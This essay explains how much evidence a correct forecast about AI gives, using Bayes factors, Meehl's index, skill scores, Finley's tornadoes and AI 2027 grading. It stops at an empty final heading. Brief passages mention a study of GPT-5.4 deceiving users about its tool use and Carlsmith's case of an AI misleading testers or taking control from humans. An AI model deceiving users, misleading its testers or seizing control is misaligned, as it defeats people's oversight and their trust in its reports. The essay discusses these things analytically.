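# Why a correct prediction of AI model behaviour can carry little evidential weight

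## What makes a correct prediction count as evidence

A prediction about an AI model's behaviour is a hit if it comes true under the rule fixed for judging it. How strongly a hit supports the theory or forecaster behind it depends on how likely the same outcome was under a rival theory, meaning another account of AI models that also gives the outcome a probability. If the outcome was nearly as likely under the rival theory, the hit barely supports the first one.

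Suppose a company's last two models scored 48 and then 55 per cent on a programming benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme. A forecaster with a theory of how models improve publishes two predictions about the next model, that it will score higher than the last one and that it will score between 61 and 64 per cent. It scores 62, so both predictions are correct. But a critic who thinks progress is running out, and who expected a score of about 59, also expected an improvement. The first correct prediction therefore gives no reason to prefer the forecaster's theory to the critic's view. The second does, because the critic thought the score probably wouldn't fall in that range.

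### Why people cite hits

Predictions of model behaviour can be about capability scores or about how often a model will do something unwanted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools, before they looked at the rates in real traffic. Other predictions are about whether an incident will happen by a given date. Such forecasts are useful to developers, who have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has seen how it behaves with users.

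People also cite correct predictions to win trust for claims about conditions that nobody can test yet. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the hardest case, an AI with a real chance of taking control from humans. Developers can't give an AI that chance to see whether it declines, because if it took control, nobody could try again. They have to learn from cases that are safe to test. Carlsmith gives the example of developers who want to know how an AI will act when it first meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins. They can test it first with fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills. If it behaves as they hoped with each new group, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, assuming it isn't trying to mislead them. But Carlsmith warns that the step from safe to dangerous situations may be unlike any step between safe ones.

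Forecasts of the next few years also rely on earlier correct predictions for credibility. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI systems become superhuman within a few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier scenario in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like", and AI Futures Project's *About Us* page mentions that essay when introducing him, describing it as a forecast that "held up well". Manuel's forum post *AI 2027* reproduces the new scenario's summary, which lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* made the same case by suggesting that a reader who missed the date on the 2021 essay might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

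The AI Futures Project says it starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the scenario because that is the last period that feels to its staff anything like a robust prediction. Most of the disputed claims are about later periods. Working out how much the correct predictions for 2022 to 2026 should count as evidence for those claims takes some arithmetic.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a theory against a rival are the probability of the one divided by the probability of the other. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of an outcome in a single multiplication:

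posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone sees the outcome, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the outcome on one theory divided by its probability on the rival. (If a theory leaves some quantity open, and its probability for the outcome is an average over the possible values, the ratio goes by the name of Bayes factor.)

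Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "higher than the last one" had a 99% chance of being correct under the forecaster's theory and a 98% chance under the critic's. The likelihood ratio is 99/98, or about 1.01, so someone who started at even odds between the two theories would now give the forecaster's a probability of 50.3%. Suppose also that "between 61 and 64" had a 60% chance under the forecaster's theory and a 10% chance under the critic's. The likelihood ratio is 6, so even odds become 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

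Evidence can be measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit doubles the odds, and two bits quadruple them. Bits make long records easier to total because they add when the hits are independent under each theory, whereas likelihood ratios multiply. The second hit provides 2.6 bits and the first about 0.015, so the forecaster would need about 177 independent hits like the first to match one like the second.

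If the first prediction had failed, with the new model scoring no higher than the old one, the ratio would have been 1% to 2%, which is one bit of evidence against the theory. That is nearly seventy times as much evidence as the theory could gain from the prediction being correct, which was almost none.

The weight of a correct prediction doesn't depend on how likely a person thought the theory was beforehand. A sceptic who starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the forecaster's theory is true can give the second correct prediction its full weight, which raises the odds sixfold to 6 to 20, a probability of 23%. Even after this large update, the sceptic can reasonably think the theory is probably false.

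### Popper's risky predictions and Good's weight of evidence

Karl Popper (1963) argued in *Science as Falsification* that "confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions", meaning predictions that people without the theory would have expected to fail. He contrasted Alfred Adler's theory of inferiority feelings with Einstein's theory of gravitation. Adler's theory fitted both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save one. A theory that fits both equally well gives each about the same probability as a person with no theory would, so observing either one yields a likelihood ratio near 1. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly shifted away from it, and Arthur Eddington's expedition could have photographed the 1919 eclipse and found no shift.

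Popper notes in a footnote to his best example that classical physics also predicts about half of Einstein's shift in the stars' apparent positions, if one treats light as a stream of projectiles. Against that rival, predicting only that the stars would shift was hardly risky, and only the size of the shift could distinguish the two theories. The predictions "higher than the last one" and "between 61 and 64" differ in the same way.

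Popper wanted to distinguish science from everything else. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good instead measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. He defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which equals the likelihood ratio in simple cases like the ones above. One of his examples compares a fair die with a loaded one that shows a six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which is one bit of evidence, and each other face multiplies those odds by 4/5.

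The method comes from wartime codebreaking. I. J. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Alan Turing named a unit for it, the ban, after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' tally sheets were printed. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can notice. One bit is about three decibans. The correct prediction "higher than the last one" carries less than a twentieth of a deciban, well below Good's threshold.

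Turing also noticed that if a theory is false and its rival true, the average factor in the theory's favour is exactly 1, which gives a check on any calculation of these factors. Suppose the critic is right about the benchmark. The score then has a one in ten chance of landing in the window anyway, which multiplies the forecaster's odds by 6, and a nine in ten chance of missing, which multiplies them by 4/9. The average factor is (0.1 × 6) + (0.9 × 4/9) = 1. A forecaster with a false theory can still get lucky, but can't change that average by choosing what to predict.

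### Accuracy and evidence

The critic in the example was also right about the higher score. Being right once shows little when everyone else was right too, and people can easily mistake it for a good average record or a reason for others to change their minds.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were full hits. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely each forecast seemed when it was made. Suppose, to use invented figures, that well-informed readers had given each forecast a 10% chance. They would have expected about seven hits, and 33 would be remarkable. If they had given each one an 80% chance, they would have expected about 55, and 33 would be poor. The *AI 2027 Tracker* has the same problem. It lists 27 of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* as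 confirmed, ahead or on track (only 14 of them as confirmed), but a tally of that kind counts a prediction that everybody made the same as one that nobody else would have made.

Measuring the size of a forecast's errors gives more information than counting its correct predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and treats the result as another way to forecast when more advanced AI will arrive. A long record of small errors is a good reason to consult a forecaster again on similar questions, at least if the errors are smaller than those of some simpler method, which is what a skill score measures. But the record is evidence about the forecaster and doesn't establish which theory of AI to believe.

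How much a correct prediction should change people's minds depends on what they expected. Before *AI 2027* came out, forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind it, concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive, and found the scenario farfetched. A year later they wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Because they had disagreed beforehand, those correct predictions gave them a reason to change their minds. But "farfetched" isn't a probability, and without one for each prediction, nobody can work out how much their views should have changed.

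### The same hit against different rivals

The score of 62 provided 2.6 bits of evidence against the critic. But the company's earlier models had scored 48 and 55, so anyone could have predicted 62 by adding another seven points. That forecast is a naive baseline, meaning one that needs no theory of AI and just assumes no change, a continuing trend or the usual frequency of such events. Williams and colleagues compared their estimates for GPT-5.4 with a naive baseline that assumed each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model.

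How strongly a correct prediction supports a theory depends on which rival the theory is compared with. Suppose the trend implied a 60% chance for the window, as the forecaster's theory did. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, and the correct prediction is no evidence for the theory over the trend. If a third person had given the window a 90% chance, the ratio would be 60/90, and the result would count slightly against the forecaster's theory relative to that person's view.

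The predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay differ in how much evidence they provide. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". The essay predicted that models would reach trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Kokotajlo told Collier that he got this by extending the growth in model size over the preceding years. Its success is some evidence for his judgement over that of someone who thought in 2021 that the growth was about to stop, but almost none over that of someone who had simply extended the same trend. His prediction for 2025 looks like stronger evidence, because extending the trend in model size would not have produced it. He wrote that by then size alone would no longer be the exciting thing, and developers would be making models run longer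 before answering, in "bureaucracies" where one model calls on another and a further one reviews the work.

It is hard to say how much better, because a likelihood ratio depends on the probability the forecaster gave the outcome as well as the probability a rival gave it. Kokotajlo thinks he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years", which suggests that in 2021 he did not consider those years especially likely. If he gave a particular year 20% and a rival gave it 5% (these figures are also invented), the ratio is only 4, much lower than the closeness of the match might suggest. The ratios for failed predictions have to be multiplied in too. The essay also predicted that by 2026 AI propaganda would split Americans into separate online worlds, each with its own technology. Kokotajlo concedes that he was probably wrong about that, which shifts some of the evidence back towards anyone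 who had thought it less likely than he did.

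## Stating the prediction and its rivals

The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse knew in advance which possible results they were choosing between. Light from a star that just grazes the sun might not bend at all, or it might bend by 0.87 arc seconds (the Newtonian figure) or 1.75 (Einstein's). An arc second is 1/3600 of a degree. *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) quotes their report, in which they identified these three values as the ones they most wanted to tell apart.

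Predictions about AI models are rarely stated in a form that lets a reader weigh them as evidence. The reader first has to write down the possible outcomes, the rule for deciding which of them happened, and the probability each rival theory assigned to the actual outcome before anyone knew it.

### Outcomes and judging rules

In May 2023, forecasters could answer the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2023) question *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, which concerned a public release of GPT-5 before the end of that year. There were only two possible outcomes, but people could have disputed the answer if OpenAI had released the model under another name. The rule settled this in advance by counting a model with a different name if it was the successor to GPT-4.

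Without such a rule, the judge has to decide afterwards what the words meant. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve forecasts about that year. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025. The grader rated this "mostly false" and noted that the uneven abilities of AI models make it hard to judge. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. The grader rated this "false in the relevant sense" because they didn't think counting lines of code was the right measure, but someone who did might have graded it differently. The forecast that a model would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 needs no interpretation. The best score the grader found was 37.2%.

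Vague wording makes a prediction more likely to come true, but also more likely to come true if a rival view is right. In the invented benchmark example, the forecaster predicted a score between 61 and 64, the critic gave that a 10% chance, and the model scored 62. If the forecaster had predicted "a strong improvement" instead, supporters could have counted any score from 58 upwards as a hit. The critic, who expected about 59, might have given that a 65% chance, and the forecaster 95%. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 6 to about 1.5, and the evidence from 2.6 bits to about half a bit, although the model's score is the same.

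### The inversion test

On 10 March 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, posted a list of seven predictions for the year. He expected:

- seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4
- no massive advance ("no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5")
- AI companies undercutting one another on price
- very little "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors
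- no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence
- modest lasting corporate adoption
- modest profits, split seven to ten ways

Marcus judged in *Review of past predictions* that "all seven were pretty much right on the money". He added that o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released, might need a qualification.

Marcus then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted 2024 better. This is useful because a sympathetic reader can usually find some sense in which a loosely worded prediction came true, and the test makes that reader look just as hard for a sense in which its opposite did. Habryka scored the predictions 3.25 out of 7. He thought 4 would be defensible and 5 a stretch.

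The prediction of "seven to ten GPT-4 level models" is false if there were fewer than seven or more than ten. Habryka counted over 20, using a list of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, and gave the item 0.35 of a point. He acknowledged that computing power is only a rough guide to ability. The count also depends on the unit. His list includes several models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and counting companies instead gives 11, one more than predicted. Marcus replied that there had been about two such models when he made the prediction, and that people were surprised to hear there would be more. Another commenter said that people in his own circles had expected dozens since mid-2023. Both may be right about the people they knew, in which case the result favours Marcus over his acquaintances but favours the commenter's acquaintances over Marcus.

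"No massive advance" is harder to score. Habryka marked it as plainly false because 2024 was the year of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus objected that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as the yardstick and that no GPT-5 had appeared. Habryka can fairly reply that the main clause was about advances and that GPT-5 was mentioned only in brackets. But then the verdict depends on whether reasoning models were a massive advance, and several commenters thought they weren't. If the verdict depends on the brackets instead, OpenAI could have made the prediction false just by naming one of its reasoning models GPT-5. Marcus's list had no rule for handling that problem, unlike the RAND question.

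Habryka gave 0.1 on profits, partly because the chip maker Nvidia was earning enormous sums. That seems unfair to Marcus, who evidently meant the companies that build the models. He had written in *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, published the same month as the list, that profitability was in question because big models are expensive to build. Habryka also had a stronger complaint, that he could find only about three companies with a large share of the business at that level, not seven to ten.

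The opposite has to cover everything the prediction leaves out. For "modest lasting corporate adoption", Habryka's opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. A year of fast but unexceptional adoption would fit neither version. (He thought 2024 was in fact among the fastest. Marcus answered that companies trying AI out is not the same as adopting it, and nobody could yet know whether the adoption would last.)

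Marcus's prediction of "No robust solution to hallucinations" in 2024 easily passes the inversion test. Habryka called it unambiguously correct, and its opposite, that someone would find a robust solution that year, is just as clearly wrong. But the test only establishes whether a prediction came true. Suppose, for illustration, that an optimist about AI had given this one a 95% chance. Even if Marcus was certain of it, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the correct prediction is almost no evidence for his view of AI over the optimist's.

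### Meehl on narrow predictions

The psychologist Paul Meehl complained for decades that his colleagues tested their theories with predictions that were too easy. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) gives the example of a theory of the weather. If the theory predicts that it will rain at some point next April, and it does, nobody will be impressed. If the theory correctly names the five days on which it will rain, people will take an interest, and if it also gets the amount of rain on each day right, they will take it very seriously. A theory gets what Meehl calls "money in the bank" by predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were wrong.

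Many predictions in psychology were closer to the first kind. Meehl and David Lykken tested every pair of 45 variables from one large survey and found a statistically significant relationship in 92% of the pairs. A researcher who predicted only that two of these variables were related would have been right 92% of the time without any theory, so the likelihood ratio for a hit could be at most 1/0.92, or 1.09. Predicting the direction of the relationship is harder, but Meehl pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that with enough data a worthless theory will still get the direction right about half the time, so a hit provides at most one bit of evidence. Better measurement makes a physicist's numerical prediction harder to confirm, because smaller errors become visible, but it makes a psychologist's directional prediction easier to confirm.

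Meehl proposed an index to measure how much credit a prediction deserves. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets it out:

index = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (size of the miss ÷ plausible range)

intolerance = 1 − (width of the prediction ÷ plausible range)

The plausible range, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*, covers all the values people would have taken seriously beforehand. Suppose that for the invented benchmark it ran from 50 to 75. The prediction "between 61 and 64" is 3 points wide, so its intolerance is 0.88. Since it was a hit, its closeness is 1 and its index is 0.88. "Higher than 55" allows 20 of the 25 points, so its index is only 0.2. If the model had scored 66, the narrow prediction would have missed by 2 points and still had an index of 0.81, far higher than the easy hit. Most people would also rank the narrow forecaster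 higher, whereas a simple count of hits and misses would favour the other one.

But the index scores precise forecasts too highly when they are badly wrong. If someone had predicted a score between 51 and 54, and the model scored 62, the index would be 0.60, three times as high as for "higher than 55". Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, tested the index under varying conditions and found the same weakness, with precision affecting it far more than accuracy did. A likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a forecaster who was confident of 51 to 54 must have given 62 a low probability.

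Width is also only a stand-in for how surprising the result would be without the theory, which is what Meehl cared about. The window from 61 to 64 is narrow, but 62 would not have surprised anyone who had extended the trend.

### What the theory could not have fitted

A theory can match a result closely even when no result could have contradicted it. Many theories contain free parameters, which are numbers that the user chooses to fit the data. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argued that psychologists were wrong to accept such theories on the basis of a good fit. To judge how much a good fit should count, a reader needs to know which results the theory couldn't have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any of them was likely beforehand.

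All three matter for the benchmark score of 62. If the forecaster's theory had a setting for "how fast progress is slowing", and adjusting it could have produced any score from 50 to 75, then the theory excluded none of the scores anyone expected. If running the same test twice can change the score by three points, a 62 doesn't firmly rule out the critic's 59. And if the theory excluded only scores below 40, it had no real chance of failing, because nobody expected a score that low. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, requires that the theory could plausibly have failed the test.

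Flexibility reduces the support a theory can gain from a correct prediction, because the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1. Suppose a theory can explain either a big jump in a model's score or a stall, depending on how one sets its parameters, and gives each a 50% chance. If a rival also gives each 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1 whichever happens. If the rival gives the jump 80%, a jump counts against the flexible theory, with a ratio of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, even though its supporters can explain the jump. They may feel that the theory predicted it, because once they know the answer they can choose the setting that makes the jump nearly certain, but they hadn't chosen that setting beforehand.

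Similarly, people sometimes rescue a theory after a failed prediction by changing an assumption around it, for instance by claiming that the company held back its best model. Gershman (2019) calls such a change ad hoc when it adds unconfirmed claims designed specifically to explain away the contrary evidence. Sometimes the excuse is true, and Meehl thought a theory with a strong enough record of successful predictions deserved some patience of this kind. But anyone who would have accepted the excuse should admit that the prediction had a fair chance of failing even if the theory were true, and should lower the probability of success under the theory accordingly.

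### When the rival is "the theory is false"

People who cite a correct prediction often want to show that a theory is true, not just better than a particular critic's view. Its rival is then "the theory is false", which covers many different theories, including ones nobody has thought of, and each gives the outcome a different probability.

Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. L. J. Savage suggested that one can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", though he admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague. George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we don't know it. Dennis Lindley didn't see the difficulty. He thought any such calculation was conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and he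 would add a brilliant new one if somebody thought of it tomorrow.

In symbols, with the rivals numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on:

P(outcome | theory false) = w₁ × P(outcome | rival 1) + w₂ × P(outcome | rival 2) + ...

The weights w add up to 1, and each is a rival's share of the probability that the theory is false. Suppose a reader gives 40% of the weight to the critic, who gave the window from 61 to 64 a 10% chance, 40% to the trend, which implied 60%, and 20% to explanations nobody has proposed. The first two contribute 0.04 and 0.24, and the unknown explanations could contribute from 0 to 0.2, so the window's probability if the theory is false is between 0.28 and 0.48. The forecaster gave the window 60%, so the likelihood ratio is between 1.25 and 2.1. This range depends on the weights the reader chose.

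Of the few ways to deal with this, naming a specific rival gives the clearest answer, since one can usually find a person who holds the rival view and ask them for a probability. This suits an actual disagreement between two people. But both may be wrong, and *G.A. Barnard* warns that a comparison of this kind can favour one hypothesis when there is no real evidence for either. If the benchmark's questions had leaked into the model's training data, the ratio between forecaster and critic would still be 6, but neither would have understood why the model scored 62.

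A naive baseline is a good default rival when no one has stated a competing view. Anyone can calculate it from public figures, and using it prevents a forecaster from choosing an especially weak rival. But many theories imply that a trend will continue or that it will break, so beating the baseline doesn't show which theory is right. Tying with the baseline doesn't refute a theory either, because the theory may correctly explain the trend.

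Someone who claims that a correct prediction shows the theory to be true can most honestly answer with a range, such as 1.25 to 2.1. The range will often be wide. If it includes 1, the correct prediction hasn't shown even that the theory is more likely than before, and the person citing it should instead compare the theory with a named rival.

### When nobody stated a probability

Marcus's list has no probabilities, and neither do most predictions that people cite later. Asking the participants afterwards what people had expected doesn't help much. In the argument over his list, Marcus recalled that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, while Habryka didn't believe that anyone in late 2023 had expected it within a few months.

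A commenter checked the prediction markets and found that, between March 2023 and January 2024, the chance of GPT-5 arriving in 2023 never rose above 13%, which supports Habryka. But in January 2024 the chance of it arriving before 2025 was 76% in one market, so Marcus was right that most people there expected it in 2024. The chance was lower on Metaculus (2023), a forecasting site. On a question tied to whether legislators would introduce limits on language models, its users' median date for GPT-5 was 22 January 2025 when forecasting closed on 1 January 2024. Their earlier quartile was 15 June 2024, and a straight line between the two dates gives about a 48% chance of an announcement by the end of 2024.

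These figures limit how much evidence the correct prediction could provide in Marcus's favour. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the narrow prediction "no GPT-5 in 2024" was correct on any reading. The market probability of that outcome was 24%, and the Metaculus users' was about 52%. Marcus's own probability is unknown but can't have been more than 100%, so the likelihood ratio in his favour was at most 1/0.24, or 4.2, against someone who agreed with the market, and 1/0.52, or 1.9, against someone who agreed with the Metaculus users.

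When sources disagree like this, it is safer to use the highest probability that the rival could reasonably have given to the actual outcome. Otherwise it is too easy to make a prediction look bold by quoting whoever was most wrong. Here that gives a bound of 1.9, or slightly less than one bit. The Metaculus figure also seems closer to opinion in March, when Marcus posted his list, since another commenter remembered the markets having a median of December 2024 when he checked them in May.

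A naive baseline would lower the bound further. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months apart, and another gap of that length would have put GPT-5 in December 2025. One gap is a weak basis for a forecast, but someone who relied on it might have given "no GPT-5 in 2024" an 80% chance (an invented figure), which would make the ratio at most 1.25.

The words "or disappointing GPT-5" also lower the bound, because they gave Marcus a second way to be right, though he turned out not to need it. Suppose the Metaculus users thought that GPT-5, if it arrived in 2024, had a one in five chance of disappointing people. They would then have given Marcus's full wording a probability of 0.52 + (0.48 × 0.2), or about 62%, and the bound against them would drop from 1.9 to 1.6.

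## Scoring a forecast against a naive baseline

A likelihood ratio needs a probability from each side, but most forecasters publish plain numbers or yes-or-no predictions. A reader can still compare their errors with those of a naive baseline. The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the forecasts removed:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that scores the same as the baseline has a skill of 0. A forecast that scores worse than the baseline has a negative skill, with no lower limit.

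In the invented benchmark example, two models scored 48 and 55 and the next one scored 62. If the middle of the forecaster's window, 62.5, counts as the forecast, it missed by half a point. The persistence forecast, which says that the next value will equal the last one, missed by 7, so the forecaster's skill against it is 1 − 0.5/7, or 0.93. But the trend forecast, which adds another seven points, was exactly right, so the forecaster did worse than that baseline. Skill against the trend forecast is undefined because the formula would divide by an error of zero. A skill of 0.93 therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

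For yes-or-no events, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. (The log score is an alternative with a closer link to likelihood ratios.) The formula keeps the same form:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecast's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Suppose two out of ten possible events happened. A forecaster gave 60% to the two that happened and 10% to the other eight, for a Brier score of 0.04. Someone who knew only the base rate and gave every event 20% would have scored 0.16, so the forecaster's skill relative to that baseline is 0.75. The skill is 0.84 relative to someone who gave every event 50%, which always scores 0.25.

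### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether each of 18 districts would have a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives his results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

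Finley was right in 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado forecasts, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who knew nothing about the weather and always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley made 95 errors and this baseline would have made 51, so his skill relative to it is 1 − 95/51, or about −0.86.

Finley's forecasts contained real information about tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of the time when he forecast one and 0.85% of the time when he didn't, so tornadoes were about 33 times as common after his warnings. But the warnings lowered his percentage of correct forecasts, because that measure counts a false alarm the same as a missed tornado. A forecaster who wants the highest percentage should therefore say "no tornado" even when the chance of one is 28%.

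Gilbert proposed subtracting the hits that Finley could have got by luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 warnings issued at random would have hit about 1.8 of them. Gilbert subtracted this 1.8 from Finley's 28 hits, leaving 26.2, and from the 123 occasions with a warning, a tornado or both, leaving 121.2. Dividing the first number by the second gives a score of 0.216. Someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero.

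The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some share of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. The infallible share is Peirce's score, and it equals the fraction of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the fraction of quiet occasions on which he gave a false alarm:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

A forecaster who always says "no tornado" again scores zero, as does one who always says "tornado". But this score penalises false alarms only lightly when the event is rare. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, notes that the score is then close to the fraction of tornadoes detected. Finley's 72 false alarms lowered his score by less than 0.03, and ten times as many would have lowered it by only 0.26.

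The mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated a lower figure, 0.142. He also criticised the original percentage most harshly, calling it "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". Finley's forecasts also have a Brier skill score of 0.142 if one restates them as probabilities, 28% after a warning and 0.85% otherwise, and compares them with a constant base rate of 1.8%.

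Finley's tornado forecasts score anywhere from −0.86 to 0.52, depending on the measure. Always expecting no tornado would produce fewer errors than following his forecasts, but a farmer deciding when to stay near the cellar should still use them.

### Which baseline is fair

Weather forecasters mostly use two baselines, persistence and the base rate for the place and season. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, recommends using whichever simple method is most accurate. He adds that a weighted combination of the two is more accurate than either alone, so forecasts show less skill when measured against it. Researchers had by then known this for about thirty years but had barely changed how they scored forecasts. Lloyd Hughes et al. (2004) go further, describing a "no skill" control forecast for testing elaborate models of El Niño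 that combines persistence, the recent trend and the base rate.

For AI, a persistence forecast, which predicts no change, is a fair baseline when the quantity usually stays about where it is or when the forecast covers only a few months. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by mid-2025. The starting score was 72%, and according to the AI Futures Project the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario got the direction right but missed by 10.5 points, while persistence missed by 2.5, so the scenario's skill is −3.2.

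When a quantity has been moving steadily for some time, a persistence forecast is too easy to beat, and a trend forecast is a fairer baseline. A trend forecast requires at least two earlier values and a choice of how to extrapolate from them, because a straight line and a constant growth rate soon give different predictions.

The baseline for forecasting an event should be a base rate taken from comparable earlier cases. Finley's critics calculated theirs from the same three months that his forecasts covered. In 1889 another meteorologist, Clayton, objected that the comparison should use frequencies from an earlier period. This is better because a forecaster in March cannot know how many tornadoes there will be by the end of May. If the forecast is about how often a new model will misbehave, the previous model's rate can be the baseline, as it was for GPT-5.4.

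Copying is the right baseline when the forecaster could see a market price or someone else's forecast. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, shows its participants the current price for each question it takes from a prediction market. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. A month later, Dominus (2026) asked in *The Copier Line* whether either group had improved on the market price.

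Of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and an AI system called Cassi came close. This comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because the price in the prompt was ten days older. But on the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than they would have by copying that older price. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Seeing the price therefore made them look far more skilled, but copying it would have scored 70.9.

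### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Human forecasters have also had trouble beating simple baselines. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, with horizons from a few years to the end of the century. By mid-2025 the outcomes were known for 38 of these questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

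The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The comparison with the public alone would have made the forecasters look much better.

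The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, and it did not beat the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Questions like these leave little room for skill. Suppose a careful forecaster gives each unlikely event a 5% chance and a crude rule gives each a 0% chance. The rule will score slightly better on every question until one of the events happens.

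This can't be the full explanation, because the participants also made large errors on quantities that could have changed, where they underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave the eventual benchmark results probabilities of 9.3% for MATH (competition mathematics), 7.2% for MMLU (exam questions) and 20.1% for QuALITY (reading comprehension). The experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. A no-change forecast would presumably have been even less accurate on these benchmarks.

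The superforecasters and the experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so a forecast of zero would have been more accurate than either. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

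The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose views about the long run to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

One possible reason is that forecasting hydrogen prices and benchmark scores has little to do with judging the risk of extinction. Another is that 38 questions, many of them easy, are too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones, in which case the tournament could have missed a real connection. More questions will be settled in 2030. People who think AI is very dangerous can't yet use this tournament to argue that they have the better forecasters, and neither can people who think it isn't.

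### The AI Digest survey

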